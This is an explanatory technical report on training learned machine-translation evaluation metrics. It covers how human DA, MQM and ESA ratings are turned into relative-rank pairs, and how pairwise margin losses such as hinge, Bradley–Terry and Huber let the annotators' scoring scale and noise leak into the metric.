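# Training evaluation metrics on human ratings with pairwise margin losses, and the risk of overfitting to the annotators' scale

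## What is a learned metric, and what human scores is it trained on?

An evaluation metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-generated output, such as a translation or a summary. A learned metric is a model trained on a large number of human ratings so that its scores agree with them. Machine translation has the most ratings of this kind because the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected them since 2006, so it is the best field for studying how these metrics work and fail.

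A sentence has too many correct translations to list, so a developer cannot mark a translation system's output against an answer key. People can rate the output, but this is expensive. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that a reliable ranking takes about 950 expert ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English. A team that changes its system every week cannot pay for that many ratings each time, so it needs a metric.

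*ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) defines a metric as a function that takes a source text, a candidate translation and, optionally, a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. The function returns a real number, with higher numbers for better translations. A metric that doesn't use a reference is called reference-free. The function usually scores one segment (a sentence or short paragraph) at a time, and a system's score is its average segment score over a test set.

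### Four families of metric

The oldest family of metrics measures surface overlap between a system's output and a reference. BLEU uses the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference and lowers the score if the output is too short, while chrF counts sequences of characters. If the reference is "The dog ran outside" and a system produces "The dog walked outside", three of the four words match, as does one of the three two-word sequences. "The dog stayed outside" gets the same two counts, even though it doesn't describe the dog going anywhere.

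Embedding-similarity metrics give credit for inexact word matches. BERTScore uses a pretrained language model to represent each word in its context as a vector, then aligns the words of the output with those of the reference by the cosine similarity of their vectors, so "walked" can earn partial credit for "ran". Likelihood metrics, such as BARTScore and Prism, instead use the probability that a pretrained text generator assigns to the output. Prism's generator is a paraphrasing model.

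Unlike these three families, the fourth learns from human quality ratings. This report calls its members learned metrics, and the best known are COMET and BLEURT. The original COMET metric (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained multilingual model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. It then computes products and absolute differences between the vectors and feeds them to a small network that outputs a score. Training minimises the squared error between that score and the human one. The same paper describes a variant that learns from better/worse pairs instead.

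*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds a more recent type, which prompts a large language model to judge a translation. The types have since begun to overlap. MetricX-25, an entry described in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), starts from the language model Gemma 3 but is fine-tuned on human ratings, so it belongs to the same family as COMET.

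### How people score a translation

The ratings come mainly from three protocols, and each produces a different kind of number. A tutorial example in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. The German source is "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside"), and the translation is "The dog walked outside".

Under Direct Assessment (DA), an annotator reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. No rule connects errors with points, so one annotator might give a sentence 85 and another 70 while both follow the instructions. WMT made DA its official protocol in 2017 and added verbal descriptions to the scale in 2022. For the 2020 campaign, crowd workers rated translations into English against a reference, while researchers and translators rated translations out of English against the source. WMT has since moved to the two protocols below,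 but DA remains the most abundant training data for learned metrics, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error with a category and a severity, and a formula computes the score. In the scheme of Freitag and colleagues, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the penalty runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. "Walked" is one minor error, so the sentence scores 1. WMT now writes such penalties as negative numbers. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the power to tell systems apart. The MQM data used for the first COMET instead gave critical errors 10 points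 and divided the penalty by sentence length, on a scale from minus infinity to 100.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categorizing them, and then sets a slider from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In the tutorial, annotators are asked to mark "walked" as a minor error and set the slider to 80. The table shows the tutorial's slider values for four translations of the German sentence, next to the penalties for the same marks under the MQM weights.

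| Translation | Error marked in the tutorial | ESA score | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | none | 100 | 0 |
| The dog walked outside. | "walked", minor | 80 | 1 |
| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside", major | 20 | 5 |
| The walked outside. | missing "dog", major | 5 | 5 |

Scores on one scale cannot be converted to the other. The first minor error lowers the ESA score by a fifth of its range but the MQM score by a twenty-fifth, and the last two translations have the same MQM score but ESA scores 15 points apart.

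Real annotations differ in the same way. On WMT's 2023 English–German data, Kocmi and colleagues found that 30.8% of MQM annotations contained no errors, whereas only 5.2% of DA scores were 100. MQM scores therefore cluster at zero, with a long tail of bad segments, while ESA scores spread over the whole slider. MQM scores also depend on length, since doubling both a text's length and its number of errors doubles the penalty (unless errors are capped), even though the quality is the same.

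Annotators using the same protocol can produce very different scores. WMT's MQM annotators marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment. Other experienced MQM annotators, hired by Kocmi's team, marked 0.53 on the same segments, and the average penalty fell from 7.1 to 1.2. DA averages also vary by language pair, from 51 for German–Czech to 91 for Hindi–Bengali, though part of that gap must reflect real differences between the systems. A human score therefore reflects both the quality of a translation and the annotators' scale, meaning its units, its range and the habits of the people who used it.

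### How far annotators agree

Experts who apply the same protocol to the same translations still disagree a good deal. Kendall's rank correlation, a common measure of agreement, compares how two annotators order pairs of translations. It ranges from −1 (opposite order every time) through 0 (chance) to 1 (same order every time). Tan and Monz cite values of about 0.2 to 0.45 for WMT's expert MQM data. Ignoring ties, these values mean that two experts order a pair the same way between 60 and roughly 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

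That range is rough because the two studies behind it measured different things. Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Are References Really Needed?*, computed Kendall correlations between English–German annotators. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 also means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and found 0.22 for Chinese–English and 0.23 for English–German. They also chose systems of similar quality, on which annotators disagree most easily. Showing annotators two translations side by side raised alpha to 0.25 and 0.36 when they still marked errors, but only to 0.24 for both language pairs when they just picked the better translation.

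Annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. When Kocmi's team had annotators repeat their work after two months, the linear correlation between first and second scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM. Kendall's measure reverses the order (0.15 for ESA and 0.21 for MQM), so neither protocol is clearly more consistent on this test.

Some of the disagreement between annotators is only a difference in strictness, which researchers can correct for. The six Chinese–English annotators in the study by Freitag and colleagues rated similar amounts of text from every system, yet their average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. Researchers usually correct for this with z-normalisation, which subtracts the annotator's mean from each score and divides the result by that annotator's standard deviation.

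z = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

Suppose two annotators rate the same three translations. The lenient one gives 70, 80 and 90, and the strict one gives 20, 50 and 80. In the raw scores, the lenient annotator's worst translation (70) scores higher than the strict annotator's middle one (50). Subtracting each annotator's mean (80 and 50) and dividing by their standard deviation (8.2 and 24.5) turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the standardized scores match exactly.

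The correction works here because both people rated the same translations. If the first annotator had received better translations, it would have erased a real difference in quality. This could happen in practice, because WMT's 2020 campaign rated different subsets of documents for different systems. In its Chinese–English results, DeepMind's system ranked first on raw scores but sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. Z-normalisation also doesn't change the shape of a distribution. If a third of an annotator's MQM scores are zero, a third of their z-scores will share a single value.

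Developers still normalise the scores, often because they have no alternative. Rei and colleagues z-normalised each annotator's MQM scores, averaged the three annotators' scores for each translation, and flipped the sign so that higher meant better. In the study of unseen domains, Zouhar and colleagues had to normalise MQM scores because training on the raw ones was too unstable.

### How researchers grade a metric

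Researchers grade a metric by comparing its scores with human scores that it did not train on, either at segment level, on individual translations, or at system level, on averages for whole systems. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reviews nearly two decades of WMT practice and finds no consensus on the right measure of agreement, and each measure in use discards some information.

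Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line, so a metric that orders every translation correctly but along a curve scores below 1. It is also sensitive to outliers. When Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added one extreme point to a small noisy example, Pearson's correlation was 0.99 and Kendall's was 0.82.

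The Kendall-like formula, which WMT has used in several versions, looks only at order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of concordant pairs, which the metric and the humans rank in the same order, and D is the number of discordant pairs. With 70 concordant pairs out of 100, τ is 0.4. The formula ignores how far apart the two translations' scores are, and it drops every pair that the humans scored equally. WMT's 2019 version counted ties in the metric's scores as discordant. Dropping human ties did little harm when they were rare, but in WMT's 2022 MQM data up to 53% of pairs were tied, mostly because neither translation had an error.

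Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed pairwise accuracy with ties, the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as tied. In their example, six translations have human penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and misorders one of the fifteen pairs. A second returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, giving different scores to the four perfect translations. The Kendall-like formula gives the first metric 0.78 and the second the maximum of 1.0, while pairwise accuracy gives them 0.93 and 0.60.

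Most learned metrics output long decimals and almost never tie, so the procedure includes tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as equal when they differ by less than a threshold chosen to maximise the accuracy. The measure still does not account for the size of the differences. WMT's version also compares only translations of the same source sentence, so it does not test whether a metric's scores are comparable across source sentences.

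At system level, plain pairwise accuracy asks how often the metric and the humans prefer the same system. It treats a photo finish and a landslide alike. Soft pairwise accuracy, the proposal of Thompson and colleagues that WMT adopted in 2024, takes certainty into account. For each pair of systems it computes two p-values, p from the human scores and q from the metric's, by shuffling at random which system produced which translation and counting how often chance yields a gap at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that nothing separates them. The pair then contributes

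1 − |p − q|

and the final grade is the average over all pairs. If the humans are sure (p = 0.01) and the metric leans the same way without much confidence (q = 0.40), plain accuracy awards a full point and the soft version 0.61. If both see a near tie but lean opposite ways (0.49 and 0.51), plain accuracy awards nothing and the soft version 0.98. What it ignores is the size of a gap once the p-value has reached 0 or 1, along with any errors on single translations that cancel out in the average.

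Adding 20 points to every score a metric produces, or halving every score, changes none of these measures. A metric can therefore get a perfect result on all of them even if it gives 80 to translations that annotators would give 40.

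## How are quality scores turned into better and worse pairs?

Most measures for grading a metric reward it for putting translations in the right order, so a developer may prefer to train it on order as well. WMT's annotators mostly score translations one at a time, though, so someone has to build the comparisons out of the scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group the rated outputs by input, so that each group contains translations of one source sentence.
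2. Compare every two outputs in a group. A group of n outputs yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Drop the near-ties, meaning pairs whose scores differ by no more than a chosen threshold.
4. In each remaining pair, label the output with the higher score "better" and the other "worse".

Converting the scores produces relative-rank pairs. Each training record usually holds the source, the reference, the better translation and the worse one. *T5SCORE* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also keeps the two human scores, so that training can require a wider margin where the ratings are further apart.

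Suppose an annotator gives translations A, B, C and D of one sentence 92, 80, 61 and 32 points, and the threshold is 25. A second annotator ranks them in the same order but uses only the top half of the scale, giving 96, 90, 80.5 and 66, so every gap is half as wide.

| Pair | First annotator's gap | Result | Second annotator's gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | dropped | 6 | dropped |
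| A and C | 31 | A better | 15.5 | dropped |
| A and D | 60 | A better | 30 | A better |
| B and C | 19 | dropped | 9.5 | dropped |
| B and D | 48 | B better | 24 | dropped |
| C and D | 29 | C better | 14.5 | dropped |

The first annotator contributes four training pairs and the second only one, although they ranked the translations identically. Even the four pairs don't preserve the whole ranking. They require A to score above C and C above D, but B only has to score above D, so a metric could score B above A or below C and still satisfy all four.

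### From direct ranking to DARR

WMT used to collect comparisons directly by having annotators rank up to five outputs on one screen, so a full screen gave ten pairs. When grading metrics on single sentences, WMT (2015) excluded pairs that the annotators had ranked as ties. WMT (2016) used both rankings and Direct Assessment (DA), and DA became the official method a year later. One argument for DA, given in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017), was that ranking unfairly penalised a translation that often shared the screen with very good ones, whereas DA annotators see one translation at a time.

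The change caused a shortage of ratings at segment level. A system's average over many sentences is stable even if each sentence has only one rating, but a single translation needs about 15 ratings for a reliable average. WMT collected that many for samples of 560 translations per language pair, but could not get enough for translation from English into Czech, German, Finnish, Latvian and Turkish.

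For those five language pairs, Bojar and colleagues converted the available DA scores into relative ranks, which they called DARR. They took every source sentence with at least two rated translations, formed all possible pairs of those translations, and dropped pairs whose scores were within 25 points of each other. This left 32,810 of 67,404 pairs for English–Czech, but only 247 of 597 for English–Turkish.

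This stopgap became the standard. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, applied it to all 18 language pairs, because collecting 15 ratings per translation would have been wasteful for a campaign that mainly needed system averages. Their counts add up to about 1.53 million possible pairs, of which 572,000 (37%) cleared the threshold. WMT built such pairs to test metrics, but Rei and colleagues trained COMET-RANK, the variant of COMET that learns from pairs, on the 2017 and 2018 sets.

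Annotators did not have to see the two translations in a DARR pair together. DARR pairs therefore do not benefit from any gain in consistency that comes from showing people both translations at once, such as the one Song and colleagues found in part of their study.

### Where the threshold comes from

WMT chose a threshold of 25 points because that is the distance between the tick marks on the DA slider, which are at 25, 50 and 75. Two scores must be more than one interval apart to count as different. This convention is reasonable, but it isn't based on a measurement of how much annotators' scores vary by chance.

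Such a threshold makes labels more reliable, but it discards many pairs and leaves some labels wrong, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose B is truly 10 points better than C, and each rating has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Without a threshold, 32% of such pairs get the wrong label. With a 25-point threshold, only 29% of the pairs remain, and 17% of those are still labeled wrong. If the two translations are equally good, 24% of the pairs remain, and their labels are random.

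The number of pairs that survive also depends on how widely the scores spread. In the 2019 data, 56% of the Gujarati–English pairs cleared the 25-point threshold, compared with 21% of the English–Chinese pairs. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* that the English–Chinese share fell to 17% in 2020, when 12,652 of 72,581 pairs survived. They also averaged the scores over whole documents and applied the same threshold. Averaging narrows the gaps, and only 651 of 6,667 English–Chinese document pairs survived, or about 10%. The counts alone can't show whether a low share means that the systems were close or that the annotators used little of the scale.

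Tan and Monz keep the 25-point threshold for DA when they build training pairs for ReMedy, but for MQM they set it at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 25, which is the penalty for one minor punctuation error. They reason that MQM is more fine-grained, so even a punctuation error can make a meaningful difference. The DA threshold is a quarter of its scale, while the MQM threshold is 1/250 of its scale.

The two thresholds can produce different training data from the same judgements. In the earlier example, "The dog ran outside" and "The dog walked outside" had MQM penalties of 0 and 1. That difference is ten times the MQM threshold, so the pair is kept. Their slider scores were 100 and 80, so a 25-point rule would drop it. The low MQM threshold keeps many real but small differences, but it also lets in more noise, because an annotator who overlooks one minor error in the worse translation can turn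 a valid pair into a tie or reverse its label.

Filtering pairs by their score gap is older than today's learned metrics. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, used it to tune statistical translation systems, which rank candidate translations by a weighted sum of their features. A sentence can have thousands of candidates, and listing every pair would have produced billions of training examples, so they sampled 5,000 pairs per sentence, discarded those whose scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the widest gaps. These scores came from a sentence-level approximation of BLEU, not from human raters. Each pair supplied two examples, one for each order, to give the classifier equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

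Hopkins and May deliberately favoured pairs with wide score gaps because they wanted the system to rank good translations above bad ones and did not need it to distinguish small differences. This suits a translation system choosing among its own candidates better than it suits a metric that has to compare two strong systems. They chose their settings by trial and error on one Urdu–English system and then kept them fixed.

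They got similar results from an alternative with no fixed threshold. It accepts a pair with a probability that rises with the pair's gap and is centred on the average gap for that sentence, so the cut-off moves with the scores. Scaling the threshold to each annotator's scores would similarly help the annotator who uses half the range. Twenty-five points is about 1.1 standard deviations of the first annotator's four scores, and a threshold of 1.1 standard deviations keeps the same four pairs for both annotators. Like z-normalisation, though, this would magnify trivial differences if an annotator happened to see only translations of similar quality.

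Direct tests of different thresholds are harder to find. *COIG-P* (2025), which describes a Chinese dataset for training chat models, varied the threshold on pairs built from 1,000 queries. The trained model improved as the threshold rose to 2.0 and got gradually worse beyond that. The 2.0 threshold doesn't transfer to metrics trained on human ratings, because language models scored these responses and the trained model was a chat model. Raising the threshold removes close pairs and also shrinks the training set, and either may explain the decline.

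### What pairing removes and what it keeps

A simple model of a human score shows which parts of the annotators' scale drop out:

score = b + k(q + p + d) + e

Here b is the annotator's leniency and k is how widely the annotator spreads scores. Inside the brackets, q is the quality of the translation compared with others of the same source, p is any preference that annotators share but that isn't quality, and d is how easy the source is to translate. The last term, e, is random error. If one annotator rates two translations of the same source, the gap between the scores is

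gap = k[(q₁ − q₂) + (p₁ − p₂)] + (e₁ − e₂)

Leniency (b) and input difficulty (d) cancel. An annotator who takes 20 points off every translation in the example still scores A 31 points above C. Likewise, a hard legal sentence with translations at 45 and 15 produces the same kind of training pair as an easy sentence with translations at 98 and 68. A metric trained by regression would have to predict a lower score for the better translation of the legal sentence than for the worse translation of the easy one.

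Because both translations in a pair come from the same source sentence, the labels contain no direct information about whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of another. A user who wants to flag every bad translation in a document needs that information.

The spread k cannot reverse a label, but it still affects which gaps clear the threshold, as with the half-range annotator, and it affects the margin if training uses the size of the gap. The pairs also still reflect preferences that annotators share. If annotators generally give longer translations more points than they deserve, the longer translation will be labeled better too often, and a metric can learn length as a shortcut.

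The gap between two scores contains the random error of both, so if those errors are independent, the gap's error has twice the variance of a single score's. Taking the gap also cancels an annotator's leniency only to the extent that the leniency is constant. An annotator who becomes stricter during a long session will penalise whichever translation comes later.

### Pairs rated by two different people

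An annotator's leniency cancels out of a comparison only if that annotator rated both translations. But the DARR rule, as Ma and colleagues state it, uses every pair of judgements on different translations of the same source and doesn't require both to come from the same annotator.

Suppose the first annotator rates B at 80, and a colleague who is 40 points stricter rates A at 52 instead of 92. B now leads by 28 points. The threshold removed this pair when one person rated both translations, but now it keeps the pair with the wrong label. If the colleague rates A and the first annotator rates C, the scores are 52 and 61, and the threshold removes a pair with a clear winner as a near-tie.

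Ma and colleagues argue that they avoid inconsistency by relying on known volunteers and on crowd workers who passed quality control. Such checks can exclude careless workers, but two careful people may still differ in strictness. Z-normalising the scores before pairing would reduce the problem. But Tan and Monz build their pairs from raw ratings, and Mathur and colleagues applied the 25-point rule to raw document averages. A safer procedure would pair only scores from the same annotator, but it would discard many comparisons. WMT's published counts do not separate pairs rated by one person from pairs rated by two, so they can't be used to measure how often this problem arises.

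### Pairs that share a translation

Pairing also makes a dataset look larger than it is. WMT's 2019 Kazakh–English data contained 1,000 source sentences with 11 rated translations each. These 11,000 translations produced 55,000 pairs before filtering by the threshold, and each translation appeared in ten of them.

One bad rating can therefore spoil many labels. In the worked example, suppose the annotator meant to give D 90 points but slipped on the slider and gave it 32. D is labeled the worse translation in three of the four surviving pairs, and all three labels would be wrong. With the correct score, D would nearly tie with A and B, and its pair with C would reverse.

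Pairs from the same source sentence are not independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow. Resampling whole source sentences gives a better interval. If a developer puts pairs from one sentence in both the training and validation sets, the validation score partly reflects translations that the metric has already seen.

Sentences with many rated translations also get disproportionate weight. Five translations yield 10 pairs and 20 yield 190, so four times as many translations produce 19 times as many pairs. In 2019, English–German had an average of 19.1 rated translations per sentence and supplied 17% of all surviving DARR pairs, while French–German had 3.0 and supplied 0.2%. A developer who trains on the pooled pairs without reweighting them will get a metric shaped much more by the English–German annotators than by the French–German ones.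 Hopkins and May's limit of 50 pairs per sentence prevents most of this imbalance.

### The close pairs that the threshold removes

A team choosing between two strong systems often has to compare translations of nearly equal quality. A threshold on the score difference removes those pairs, so the metric is trained on few such close comparisons.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, suspected that this had hurt COMET-RANK. Its average Kendall correlation with human judgements on single sentences translated from English was 0.587, slightly above the 0.579 of a COMET model trained by regression on DA scores. But it ranked whole systems less well than the regression models did. Among the top five systems for each language pair, its average correlation was 0.547, against 0.653 for the DA model. The sentence-level test used DARR pairs,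 so it also had no close cases and could not have exposed the weakness.

Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the DA model had a larger pretrained encoder than COMET-RANK as well as a different training objective. A third COMET model, which predicts how much editing a translation needs, also had the larger encoder and did not train on DARR pairs, yet it scored 0.547 on the top five systems too. The correlations also varied between language pairs, with standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.33 for these three models.

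Ties between chat assistants are also more common when the models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Among model pairs with almost even results, the median share of ties was 21.1%. Across all well-sampled pairs, the tie rate fell as the gap between the models grew (a correlation of −0.575). Discarding the ties made the models look easier to tell apart than they were.

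Removing close pairs from a test set can make a metric look better than it is in the same way. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), models predicted which of two images a user would rate higher. Their accuracy rose steadily as the researchers raised the minimum rating gap for including a pair, up to the distance between neighbouring labelled points on the scale. The researchers attribute the low initial accuracy largely to noise in the ratings, not to a failure of the models. But accuracy would also rise if the small differences were real and the models couldn't detect them, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

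Some later methods keep the close pairs. Pairwise accuracy with ties keeps them in evaluation, and Deutsch and colleagues also propose reporting precision and recall separately for ties and for correct rankings, so that readers can see poor performance on either one even when overall accuracy is high. For training, *PEAR* (2026) presents a metric that reads two translations together and predicts the signed difference between their human scores. A near-tie stays in the data with a target close to zero. However, the target then depends on how widely each annotator spreads their scores. The pair A and B, which the threshold dropped for both annotators, would get a target of +12 from the first and +6 from the second.

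## How does a pairwise margin loss train the metric?

For each relative-rank pair, the metric scores both translations, a loss function turns the two scores into a single number, and the training program adjusts the metric's parameters slightly to lower that number. Training often uses millions of pairs.

A pairwise margin loss is high when the metric scores the worse of two translations higher. It falls as the better translation's score rises above the other's, toward a gap called the margin. The losses of the four metrics below differ in whether the margin depends on the human ratings and in what happens once the gap is large enough.

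### T5Score's hinge loss

T5Score uses a text generator as the metric. Its score f is the average log-probability that the generator gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the translation when it has the reference as input. Log-probabilities are at most zero, and values closer to zero are better. Qin and colleagues train it with this loss:

loss = max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + α(m⁺ − m⁻))

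Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the human scores of the better and the worse translation, and α converts rating units into units of f. The last term, α(m⁺ − m⁻), is the margin.

Suppose the better translation scores −1.20, the worse one scores −1.05, and the margin is 0.15. The loss adds the margin to the 0.15 by which the worse translation leads, so it is −1.05 + 1.20 + 0.15 = 0.30. After some training, the better translation scores −1.00 and the worse one scores −1.20. The better translation now leads by 0.20, which is more than the margin, so the same sum is negative (−0.05) and the loss is 0.

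This is called a hinge loss because its graph is a sloped line that meets a flat line at the margin. While the difference between a pair's two scores is below the margin, the gradient pushes the scores apart with the same strength, whether the difference falls short by 0.01 or by 3. Once the difference reaches the margin, the pair has no effect, so changing the margin changes when the push stops but not how strong it is.

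Qin and colleagues z-normalise the DA scores and set α to 1. Two translations that are one of the annotator's standard deviations apart must then differ by 1 in average log-probability, so the average token (by geometric mean) must be about 2.7 times as probable in the better one. Translations A and D in the earlier example were 60 points apart, which is 2.65 standard deviations if the annotator gave only those four scores. A's average token would then have to be about 14 times as probable as D's. Many pairs probably never reach their margin, since two translations of one sentence tend to share a lot of words. The gradient from such a pair is the same whether the margin is 1 or 3, so the size of the rating gap makes no difference.

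For half of the training examples, f is the log-probability of the reference given the translation, instead of the reverse. T5Score's final score is the average of the two log-probabilities.

### COMET-RANK's fixed margin

COMET-RANK has no layer that outputs a score. It turns each sentence into a vector and measures how far the translation lies from the source and from the reference. Rei and colleagues train it with a triplet loss, a method they took from face recognition, which compares an anchor with one item that should be near it and one that should be farther away. They use two anchors, the source s and the reference r:

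loss = max(0, d(s, better) − d(s, worse) + ε) + max(0, d(r, better) − d(r, worse) + ε)

The distance d is Euclidean and ε is the margin. Unbabel's *Source code for comet.models.ranking.ranking_metric* (2020), which implements this loss, sets ε to 1.0. The training file has columns for the source, the reference and the two translations, but none for the ratings. The loss therefore requires the same margin for two translations that are 26 DA points apart as for two that are 90 points apart.

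Suppose the better translation is 5.0 from the source and 3.0 from the reference, and the worse one is 6.2 from the source and 3.6 from the reference. The source term is 5.0 − 6.2 + 1.0 = −0.2, which counts as 0. The reference term is 3.0 − 3.6 + 1.0 = 0.4, so training will keep moving the better translation towards the reference and the worse one away from it.

COMET-RANK scores a single translation by taking the harmonic mean D of its two distances and returning 1/(1 + D). The two translations above get 0.21 and 0.18. Because the margin applies to distances, the same difference in distance can produce very different gaps in the final scores. Translations with D of 1 and 2 score 0.50 and 0.33, while those with D of 9 and 10 score 0.10 and 0.09.

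Rei and colleagues point out another mismatch between the loss and the final score. The loss gives both anchors equal weight, but the harmonic mean used in the score is more sensitive to the smaller distance. For the better translation above, a small change in its distance from the reference changes D about 2.8 times as much as the same change in its distance from the source.

They also tested whether the source anchor helps by training one version with it and one without, using only translations out of English, and testing both on data from the following year. The source anchor raised the Kendall-like correlation by 0.024 to 0.051 for translation out of English and by 0.107 to 0.155 for translation into English. The second gain is harder to interpret because the version without the source anchor had seen no English during this training.

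### ReMedy's Bradley–Terry loss

ReMedy adds a linear layer to a pretrained language model, and this layer outputs a score r that can be any real number. Its loss starts from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first item. It does so with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on human preferences in the same way. Tan and Monz subtract a margin inside the sigmoid:

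loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m), where m = h⁺ − h⁻

The metric gives the better and worse translations scores r⁺ and r⁻, and their human ratings are h⁺ and h⁻. Training with the margin m = h⁺ − h⁻ maximises the probability that the better translation outscores the worse one by more than m, whereas without the margin any higher score would count.

With the numbers from the T5Score example, this loss falls from about 0.85 to 0.67. It can't reach zero, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. The gradient on each score has magnitude 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m), which falls only from 0.57 to 0.49. When a pair has just met its margin, the gradient is still about half its maximum size, and widening the gap between the two scores continues to lower the loss.

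Tan, Mitani and colleagues, in *Remedy-R* (2026), later trained a successor on translation pairs by reinforcement learning.

### PEAR's two-sided loss

PEAR predicts the difference between two translations' human scores. If e is the predicted difference minus the human one, *PEAR* gives the main loss as

loss = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise

This is the Huber loss, with δ set to 4.5. It grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few very wrong ratings distort the metric less than they would under squared error. On WMT's 2024 MQM data, the average of system-level and segment-level accuracy was only slightly higher with the Huber loss (69.4) than with squared error (69.1). In preliminary tests, values of δ between 2 and 8 gave similar results.

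Strictly speaking, PEAR's loss is regression on the difference between two ratings. It rises when the gap between the metric's scores is larger than the rating gap as well as when it is smaller, whereas the other losses penalize only a gap smaller than the margin.

PEAR reads both translations at once, so the difference it predicts between them may depend on which comes first. To discourage this, the loss includes a second term, 0.1 × (Δ_AB + Δ_BA)², where Δ_AB is the predicted difference with A first and Δ_BA is the predicted difference with B first. The two should sum to zero. For whole systems, the sum was off by 19.6% of a typical score without this term and by 1.4% with it.

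The term also made comparisons among three systems, A, B and C, more consistent. The predicted difference between A and C should equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The average discrepancy fell from 56.1% to 18.9% of a typical score. T5Score, COMET-RANK and ReMedy have neither problem because they score each translation on its own.

### One pair under three losses

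The table compares three of the losses on the same pair. The lead is the better translation's score minus the worse one's. The rating gap is the margin, except in PEAR, where it is the target.

| Situation | Lead | Rating gap | Hinge | Bradley–Terry | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.045 |
| Right order, margin met | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
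| Same scores, annotators' spread doubled | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Very large lead | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

In the last row, where the lead is very large, the hinge loss is zero, the Bradley–Terry loss is lower than before, and the Huber loss is highest. COMET-RANK isn't in the table because it uses distances, but each of its two terms behaves like the hinge loss with a constant in place of the rating gap.

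Disagreement between annotators also affects the losses differently. Suppose four annotators each rate translations A and B, and each annotator's ratings form one training pair. In one case, all four rate A higher by 0.15. In the other, three rate A higher by 0.15 and the fourth rates B higher by 0.15. The table gives the metric's lead for A that minimises the total loss in each case.

| Loss | All four prefer A | Three prefer A, one prefers B |
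|---|---|---|
| Hinge | any lead of 0.15 or more | 0.15 |
| Bradley–Terry | no limit | about 1.18 |
| Huber | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The hinge loss trains the metric to separate two translations' scores by the majority's margin, and the Huber loss by the average rating gap. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the separation depends mainly on how the votes split. Even without a margin, a three-to-one vote gives the preferred translation a lead of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, however small the difference in quality. Most WMT translations have only one or a few ratings, so many pairs have a single vote, which is necessarily unanimous. For these pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the ratings set no limit on the lead.

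### How the margin lets the annotators' scale back in

How widely an annotator spreads scores can't reverse a pair's label, but it does affect training when the margin depends on the ratings. In the third row of the first table, the annotators have the same opinions as before but use twice as much of the scale. The rating gap therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.30, and the hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.10. Training starts pushing the metric's two scores apart again, although neither the translations nor their order has changed.

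The margin is α times the rating gap, so the spread k from the earlier model of a human score now multiplies the margin. Random error also changes the margin, even when the label stays correct. If an annotator's slider slips and a 30-point gap becomes a 60-point one, the margin doubles.

Z-normalisation gives T5Score some protection because it cancels a uniform doubling of the gaps, but it doesn't help when an annotator uses the scale unevenly. An annotator who scores all good translations between 90 and 100 but spreads the bad ones from 0 to 80 will produce small margins among good translations and large ones among bad ones, even where the differences in quality are equal.

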